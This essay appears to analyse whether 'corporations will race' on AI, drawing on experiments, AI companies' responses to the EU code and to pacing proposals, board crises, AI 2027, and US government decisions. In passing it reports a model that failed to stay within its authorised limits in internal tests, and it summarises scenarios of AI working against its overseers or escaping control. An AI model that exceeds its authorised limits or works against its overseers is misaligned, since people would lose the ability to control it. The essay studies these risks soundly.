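Being unsafe in every round is a bad idea against a safe rival if the maximum risk is high. But even when the maximum is 90%, a player who is unsafe once wins by half a step and has only a 10% chance of a setback. The rules therefore reward getting slightly ahead whatever the maximum risk, which may be one reason the level of risk had little effect.

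Fernández Domingos and Han recorded two predictions before collecting any data, and neither came true. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected a person's willingness to take risks to predict unsafe choices. To measure it, they had each participant choose among six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Neither the choice of gamble nor sex, age or nationality predicted unsafe choices.

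At a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the version with a 60% maximum risk. In regressions that accounted for nationality and other traits, the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant.

The rival's last choice was the best predictor in these regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

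The evidence about race position is weaker than the study's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and only when the regression also included the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. One explanation is that unsafe choices put players ahead, so those with a lead are more likely to be risk-takers.

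All the findings about rivals and position come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han planned after seeing that their predictions had failed. They also warn that these findings are associations, because earlier rounds influence both players. The mixed-effects analysis they reported for their original predictions gave different results, partly because it lets each pair have its own usual rate of unsafe choices. In that analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, an effect that just missed statistical significance. The figure was 1.9 in a similar regression that didn't allow for differences between pairs.

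Pairs differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. If a typical pair chose it half the time, a pair one standard deviation above would choose it 69% of the time, and a pair one standard deviation below, 31%. Since the experimenters formed pairs at random, some of these differences probably developed as the players responded to each other, and some were there from the start. People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing what their rival did, were somewhat more likely to choose it later.

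The situation predicted choices better than the personal traits that Fernández Domingos and Han measured, but neither predicted them well. Risk level and personal traits together improved the regression's fit by only 0.6% over giving every decision the same probability. Adding both players' last choices and their positions raised this to 3.5%. A forecaster who knew only that people chose Unsafe 58% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.243. Forecasting about a 67% chance of Unsafe when the rival had last chosen Unsafe, and 46% when the rival had last chosen Safe, would improve the score only to about 0.232.

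### A race in which effort costs money

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people in a Montreal laboratory competed in ten races each, with a new opponent every time. The first player to collect 16 points won 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two for 0.8, and losers still paid for the points they bought. If both players bought points, each received an extra one, to model how companies that do research can also learn from each other's research.

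Some players started level and others two or four points apart. Kassab and Xie's model predicts that level players will both buy two points every round. If the gap is at least two points, the follower should give up and the leader should buy only one point per round, since nobody is chasing. The average purchases followed the predicted order:

| Position at the start of a round | Long races | Short races |
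|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The model was consistent with 62.4% of choices and did best when players were level or far apart. Followers who were at least five points behind gave up 94% of the time. Small gaps led to much more competition than the model predicts. When the gap was two points, 21% of followers gave up and 61% bought the maximum, as did 73% of leaders.

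The number of points bought also varied about as much between people as between positions in the race. In long races, a quarter of people bought fewer than 0.85 points per round on average, and another quarter bought more than 1.46. The gap of 0.61 is close to the 0.63 difference between being ahead and being behind. The comparison is rough because people who buy more points also spend more time ahead. But everyone started some races ahead and others behind, so starting positions can't explain much of the variation between people.

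Players who fell behind behaved differently in the two experiments. In the Montreal races, they made less effort than leaders, while Fernández Domingos and Han report that they tended to take more risks. The rules could explain this difference. Followers in Montreal saved money by giving up, whereas in the AI race unsafe development earned more right away and a player who lost couldn't suffer a setback. To predict whether a company that is behind will hurry, as trailing disk-drive makers did, a forecaster also has to know what the company would lose by failing.

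Earlier patent-race experiments, which Kassab and Xie summarise, also produced mixed results. Zizzo found in 2002 that leaders invested no more than followers. Aghion and colleagues found in 2018 that stronger competition increased investment by players who were level but reduced it among those who were behind.

### Companies are not pairs of players

The players in both races were individuals, even when they represented companies, so neither experiment shows how groups would race. The research on groups suggests that they might choose Unsafe more often, because they are more competitive than individuals. But groups also tend to follow game theory more closely, so they might respond more to a higher risk. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90% is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two groups that played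 this way would never choose Unsafe.

Deciding for other people can also change how a person behaves, but not always in the same direction. In one experiment on Charness and Sutter's list, some players chose for themselves and a partner. About a third of participants acted differently when they were responsible for someone else, and nearly 90% of those became more cautious. In another, people who made an investment decision for their group invested more. A forecaster can't tell from these results whether a chief executive will be more careful with shareholders' money.

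The stakes were also tiny, since the AI race was part of a 20-minute session that paid £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. Nobody could lose a job or face a lawsuit, and no investor could replace a player who fell behind. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in many formal race models the catastrophe is shared. Players also saw everything their rival had done, but companies can hide their research for months.

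People may also behave differently once they have experience. In the Montreal experiment, choices came closer to the model's predictions in the second half of each session, after participants had already played five races. A company developing a transformative technology for the first time won't have had that practice.

The participants may also differ from the people who run AI companies. Founders chose to enter the race, and investors chose which founders to back. This selection could make the companies' leaders more alike than a random group of volunteers, or it could include a few people much more willing to take risks than anyone in the sample. In a race where the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, one such person could matter more to the outcome than the average behaviour of the 338 volunteers.

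## AI developers: different responses to the same events

AI companies sometimes all have to respond to the same event, such as a regulator asking them to sign a code or one of them publicly asking the others to slow down. If their responses differ, the reason must lie in the companies or their circumstances. These comparisons are less controlled than an experiment because the companies' positions weren't assigned at random. A company might refuse to sign because of who runs it, or because it sells something different from the others.

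### Signing the European code

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models only, safety and security. Companies could choose whether to sign. The law behind the code binds non-signers too, but signers get a simpler way to show that they comply.

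The big American developers answered within about three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign. So did Google, although its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law.

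The claim that "corporations will race" doesn't help much here. It could imply that companies would refuse to sign because paperwork would slow them down, or that they would sign because trouble with European regulators would slow them down more. Treating the developers as one class also works better for the safety chapter, which four of these five accepted, than for the full code, which only three accepted. A forecaster who knew those proportions in advance, but not which companies would sign, would have had a Brier score of 0.16 for the safety chapter and 0.24 for the full code, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving each company a 50% chance of signing.

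A forecaster could have expected Meta's refusal without knowing anything about its internal debates, by assuming that each company would treat European rules as it had before. In 2024 Meta had withheld some of its models from Europe because of the regulations there.

### A rival asks everyone to slow down

Fourteen months later, the developers had to respond to a proposal from another developer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's systems had been involved in a security incident that summer. He thought that more capable systems with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders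 confirm it, not stopping training.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

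So the step Anthropic took alone did not require it to move more slowly than its rivals. In Gan's model, holding back alone would have achieved much less than a common rule.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

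Nvidia has different interests because it sells chips to companies that train models, and would probably sell fewer if they all trained less. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said this more than a year before the essay, so it is only indirect evidence of his view of pacing.

| Company | European code, 2025 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
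|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Proposed the plan and committed itself to embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Signed | Agreed and matched the commitment on evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed, with complaints | Expressed support |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Agreed, but expected research to continue at the same pace |
| Meta | Refused | Implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary |
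| Nvidia | Not on the first list of signatories | Its chief executive had rejected most of Amodei's views a year earlier |

Among the five developers, Meta was the least willing both times and xAI gave a qualified answer both times. If chance had decided which company refused and which half-agreed on each occasion, the probability of the same two companies filling the same roles would have been 1 in 20. This overstates the evidence a little, because Musk's answer is easier to see as "qualified" once you know what xAI did in 2025. Still, the pattern suggests that a company's past positions help to predict its next one. All six companies in the table signed the White House accord later in September, so you couldn't tell them apart from that document alone.

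The pattern may come from the companies' positions in the race as much as from their leaders' opinions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (*Tech Policy Press*), Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in front has an obvious reason to like a rule that keeps everyone in the same order. But position explains Amodei's proposal better than it explains the other leaders' replies. Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up. By that account, Hassabis and Zuckerberg were both behind, so if position decided everything, Hassabis should have been as cool towards the plan as Zuckerberg was.

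### What the companies gave up

A chief executive gives up very little by agreeing with an essay, and doing so may please regulators, staff or investors. Pausing delays the company's work, so it's better evidence of what the company is willing to do.

Some people had noticed a slowdown before Amodei published anything. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this. Several of them may have slowed at once because they shared a concern, were repairing their security, or didn't have their next models ready.

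OpenAI made the clearest sacrifices. In September, after further security problems, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A forecaster who assumed that corporations never give up time in a race would have been wrong about both decisions. OpenAI nevertheless stayed in the race. In early December, *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

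Meta's conduct also differed from its words. When Zuckerberg argued against the need for a general slowdown, he mentioned that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security. A forecaster who ranked the companies by their support for pacing would have put Meta last, although it had held back a product. Zuckerberg may prefer that each company decide for itself whether to delay, which would also fit Meta's refusal to sign the European code.

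Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that both companies had let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they had promised. He attributed this to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, which made the promise harder to keep than to make. Both companies had this reason to fall short because each has secrets that its rivals would like to know. Knowing that a developer is a corporation is therefore more useful for predicting how it will carry out this promise than whether it will make it.

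Musk's comment raises a measurement problem. If companies continue their research but keep the results private, fewer public releases will look like a slower race even though their internal models are improving as fast as before. A forecast about "racing" has to specify whether it concerns releases or training.

### Two answers on 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect the company's existing products.

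Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted more time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of what the company did. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

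Moving the staff is probably harder to fake than the delay. Outsiders didn't know when Anthropic had planned to start training, so they can't check how much of the delay was a choice and how much could have come from late chips or an unfinished design. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei also acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

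Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on the rival. Mathur reports Amodei's view that a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the Chinese gap. The delay therefore looks minor if the race is between the US and China, but if it is between Anthropic and OpenAI, the company seems to be risking much of its advantage.

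The timing makes the motive hard to judge. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days earlier, and had raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest share offering in history. New shareholders might press for speed, but a company with that much new money can also afford to wait, and a reputation for caution may help it win customers and influence legislation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always.

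A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a different kind of limit, on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

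To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (or pieces of words) in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, while a better model that always gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity also depends on the passage and on how the model divides up words, so companies could compare results fairly only if they agreed on both.

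The two proposals would affect a leader differently. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If both delay training by six weeks, the gap stays at four months. If both have to stop at a threshold until they can show that their safeguards work, the leader reaches it first, and the follower can catch up while the leader works on its safeguards. A company should therefore prefer a common delay if it expects to be ahead and a threshold if it expects to be behind. This probably doesn't fully explain the two companies' preferences, since Amodei also wants mandatory testing that could block a model, and OpenAI's post gives a separate reason for shared standards.

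OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing, which resembles the problem of secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's post also included its own perplexity figures over time, which the company considers commercially sensitive. Publishing them gave competitors useful information and so put OpenAI at a small disadvantage. The rest of the post did not commit OpenAI to any new delay. In a post on X quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

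On 30 November, two companies with similar products, the same customers and the same public worry about losing control of AI chose different remedies. A forecast about the whole class, such as "frontier developers will ask for common rules", would have been right about both companies but would not have helped predict which one was about to delay its next model.

### What they did alike

The companies' spending is much easier to predict by treating them as a group. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Only Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are in the table above, but Amazon and Microsoft supply computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no visible effect in the total from any company's call for caution, though one may take time to appear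 because companies order chips and buildings long before they use them.

The companies also kept releasing new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were also available, and both appear in a price comparison that thezvi quotes. Amodei was asking for slower improvement in future models, so these releases don't strictly contradict his request. Still, anyone who predicted frequent releases from all the leading companies was right.

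Competition also put pressure on the companies' earlier promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks of its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The models of racing would predict this, even for a company whose founders care a great deal about safety.

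Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its training anyway. This would have surprised anyone who took the February change as proof that the company would now behave like any other. The new policy was a better basis for a forecast, because it describes a reaction function in which Anthropic's willingness to stop depends on its lead. The delay fits that function, since Karpf and others thought that Anthropic was in front when the delay began. One case can't confirm the rule. A better test would be whether Anthropic still delays when a rival has plainly overtaken it.

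The table below compares these events with the forecast that "corporations will race", taken to mean that companies will keep trying to build more capable AI and won't voluntarily accept delays.

| What happened | Does the forecast predict it? |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies planned 77% more capital spending for 2026 | Yes |
| The leading developers went on releasing new models | Yes |
| Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause | Yes |
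| Three developers signed the whole European code, one signed a chapter and one refused | No, since racing could be a reason to sign or to refuse |
| Amodei asked for slower progress and several rivals agreed | No, but talk of this kind is compatible with racing |
| OpenAI paused training and shelved a release | No, though it had a newer model out by December |
| Anthropic put off training its next model | No |

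A weaker forecast, that companies will go on competing, would fit every row, but it would also have fitted a six-month delay or a refusal by all five developers to sign the code. The strong version is more useful because it can be wrong, and it was wrong about the pauses. These lasted for weeks or a few months, so the class term is still a fair guide to what the companies will be doing in a year. It's a poor guide to whether a particular model will arrive in November or January, which may matter more to a customer or a regulator.

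### Who decides inside a company

So far the companies have appeared as single actors. For five days in November 2023, OpenAI clearly wasn't one.

At the time, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, with a duty to humanity instead of to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of its six directors removed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted three days earlier to remove Altman. By the following Wednesday, Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors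 who had voted against him were leaving the board.

A forecaster who had read OpenAI's legal documents would have known that four directors could dismiss the chief executive, as they did on Friday. Predicting his reinstatement by Wednesday also required knowing that the staff could leave together and that another employer would pay them. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the formal authority to keep him out, but insisting on it would have left the company with almost no staff.

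According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board acted because the directors and Altman had lost trust in each other, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Many people instead remember the crisis as a fight over safety and speed, which the side favouring speed won. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders can't check it in full. But if the review is right, the crisis is poor evidence that OpenAI's board tried to slow the race and failed.

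Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 is better evidence of how robust a forecast about a whole class can be. If the board had refused to reinstate him, most of the researchers would probably have continued similar work at Microsoft. The forecast that American companies would keep developing more capable models was safe either way, but whether OpenAI would be one of them depended on what a few hundred people did over a weekend.

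Nvidia's board made a similar reversal in November 2026, although the company's business is selling chips and the dispute was not about how fast to develop AI. According to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026), the chairman told investors on 17 November that the board had accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him, but on 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring him back. An investigation into a reported foreign intelligence effort to target him was still under way. The board had consulted senior government officials before the vote, and President Trump had publicly supported Huang's return. In both companies the board's formal decision lasted less than a week, but two memorable cases are not enough to estimate how often boards reverse such decisions.

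Disagreement inside a company can also exist without changing its products. MyJoyOnline reported that a few days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he feared nobody was ready for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Someone reading his post might well have wrongly guessed that OpenAI had not just launched its most powerful model. But OpenAI paused its training later that month. Pachocki's worries could have been an early sign of the pause, or the next security problem could have caused it regardless of his views.

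Employees of rival companies may agree with each other more than with their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for the title of his September essay. The letter could have pushed the chief executives towards their new position, or staff and executives could have reacted to the same events. Altman's remark that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI fits both explanations.

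The letter was a much weaker threat than the one in 2023. If, hypothetically, 20,000 people at these companies could have signed it, the 1,100 who did would be 5.5% of them, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter during the board crisis. The OpenAI employees could also get what they wanted by moving to another company, but employees who want the whole industry to slow down can't. And because the signers volunteered, their number isn't evidence of what the other employees think.

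But staff can influence their companies without threatening to leave together. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have named a practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Thezvi thinks this works but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they believe Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, competition for scarce researchers makes companies' safety practices more alike, just as competition for customers makes their products more alike. A forecaster could guess which practice will spread next from what sought-after recruits are asking for.

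### One company standing for several

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an AI race, deliberately leaves out most of these differences. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to exceed human abilities. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the American side, and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, tries to catch up. *AI 2027* explains that OpenBrain is invented to avoid singling out any real company. It places the other American developers three to nine months behind OpenBrain and gives them little to do.

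This is a sensible simplification for forecasting when somebody will first build a particular system, since a forecaster can follow the fastest developer without knowing its name. One company is also much easier to write about than six. AI 2027 does not treat OpenBrain as having a single mind, however. Which of the story's two endings follows depends on whether a small committee of company leaders and officials decides to keep using a model that may be working against them.

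In February 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on quantifiable measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and thought most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They were grading their own work, though they did report an error that reflected badly on their forecast. The grades mostly measure how fast the technology and its use advanced. They don't test whether one company can stand for several, because a scenario that portrayed six companies accurately could have made the same mistake about speed.

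The events of late 2026 are a better test of that choice, and using a single company leaves out much of what happened. In Alberto's view, two American companies were leading by September. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but OpenBrain has no close rival whose promises it might need to match. Anthropic treated a security incident at OpenAI as a reason to change its own plans, whereas a single leader can learn only from its own mistakes or those of companies behind it. Researchers who dislike how OpenBrain behaves have no equally advanced American company to join, so they can't threaten it the way OpenAI's staff threatened their board.

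The size of the gap between companies matters most when one of them is deciding whether to pause. A leader that is nine months ahead of its nearest American rival can stop for six weeks and still be far in front, so its decision depends mainly on how it sees the risk and how close China is. When two companies are almost level, each also has to guess what the other will do during those six weeks. In one of the scenario's endings, the government solves this problem by using emergency powers to transfer most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The American side comes close to being a single actor, which would be easier to forecast, only after that transfer.

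## Governments and AI: one state, several decision-makers

A government that took control of its country's AI companies would remove many of the differences between them, but its own officials could still disagree. Some arguments about AI and national security leave those officials out and treat each state as one rational actor. One example is *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would be self-defeating.

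Katzke and Futerman take their premises from people who want the United States to race. These premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage big enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend the premises, but argue that anyone who accepts them should oppose the race because of three dangers. First, a state that was about to lose might attack its rival's data centres to avoid being at the rival's mercy. Second, an AI that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Third, even if the AI obeyed its owners, they would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American victory could end American democracy.

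The race is therefore a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. With less extreme payoffs, a state has to be more confident that its rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 8 and racing together were worth 5 to each state, p would have to be more than about 71%.

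### Differences inside a state

In another of their examples, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, China has a 20% chance of building it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build it. But suppose one American agency puts the Chinese chance at 20% and another at 5%. Both agencies are rational and want the same thing, yet they will give the president opposite advice. A forecaster who knows only the national interest can't work out which advice the president will follow.

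Officials may also have different aims. The end of democracy is a loss for the country, but perhaps not for the person who expects to control the AI. If that person values building it alone at more than 10, he will race even if he is certain the rival will hold back. The warning about concentrated power therefore describes a conflict between people inside the state, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that a state chooses as one actor. The warning about losing control fits that premise better because such a disaster would harm every office, although offices could still disagree about how likely it is.

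A promise to hold back is also harder to keep if several offices could break it. Suppose two agencies in the rival state could each run a secret project, and each has an independent 80% chance of holding back. The chance that both do is 64%. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the other state should still hold back, because 64% is far above the 11% threshold. With the less extreme payoffs it should race, although it should hold back if there were only one agency with an 80% chance of doing so. Their case for cooperation can therefore hold even when a government is quite divided if a race is as dangerous as they think, but it allows for much less division if the dangers are moderate.

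In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make nuclear powers invulnerable to each other's weapons. Karl Mueller adds that even a mistaken fear of a rival's AI could provoke an attack. A forecaster who accepts both points should pay more attention to what a few leaders believe about the technology than to what it can do.

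The collection also offers less hope for treaties than Katzke and Futerman, who think outsiders could detect a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies would join for commercial reasons, such as access to government contracts, so a forecaster would have to predict their decisions separately from those of their governments.

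### Who decides in Washington

President Trump's general position on the race has been consistent. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, he refused and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing The Frontier*). When six companies signed the voluntary White House accord later that month, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

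On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, both by the end of the year. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. None of these steps limits how fast a company can develop models, so the accord is compatible with wanting to win the race.

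Other parts of government were less accommodating. The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier. Senator Josh Hawley, a member of the president's party, had already opened an inquiry into a security breach involving OpenAI's systems.

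The states have their own AI laws. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also imposes safety duties on the largest developers, takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

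| Decision-maker | What it did | Its authority | Does "the US government wants to win the race" predict this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Refused a slowdown and backed a voluntary accord | Sets federal policy, but departments have to carry it out | Yes |
| FTC | Investigated leading developers | Can investigate companies and take them to court | No |
| Congress | Opened inquiries and drafted export controls | Members can investigate without the president, but bills normally need his signature | Yes for the export controls, no for the inquiries |
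| California and New York | Passed safety laws for large developers | Can legislate unless Congress or the courts stop them | No |

The investigations and state laws may slow developers very little. If so, someone predicting only whether American companies will keep building more capable models could ignore them with little loss of accuracy. A company's lawyer would still need to consider them to predict which documents officials will demand and when.

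### Three approvals and one blacklisting

A president's decision doesn't always lead quickly to action by his government. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that worked with Nvidia, diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed denies it. The Commerce Department can put such a company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The company would then need a licence to obtain American exports, and the department would probably refuse one.

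*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly held it up each time. On 5 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, sided with Bessent. The group went to Trump, who phoned Elon Musk for advice and then told them to go ahead. Lutnick, who had warned that the controls would start a trade war, offered outside the Oval Office to "develop some options and come back".

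Caputo and Curi's account relies on six unnamed people. Most of the officials at the meeting opposed Lutnick, so the account may favour their side. The Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick, but nobody disputes how long the blacklisting took. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the list on 23 November. It had not added any company since October 2025.

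A forecaster who treated each of the three approvals as a decision by "the US", and gave a 90% chance that the blacklisting would follow within a month, would have been wrong twice and right once. Their Brier score would be 0.54, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% each time. Three cases are too few to show how often presidential decisions stall, but they suggest that 90% was too confident.

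Knowing the formal rules wouldn't have helped much. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides whom to list. By early November, the heads of State, Defense and Treasury all wanted action. Bessent later complained on television that Commerce "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. If he was right, Commerce could delay the rule because it had to write it, even when most of the other departments wanted it.

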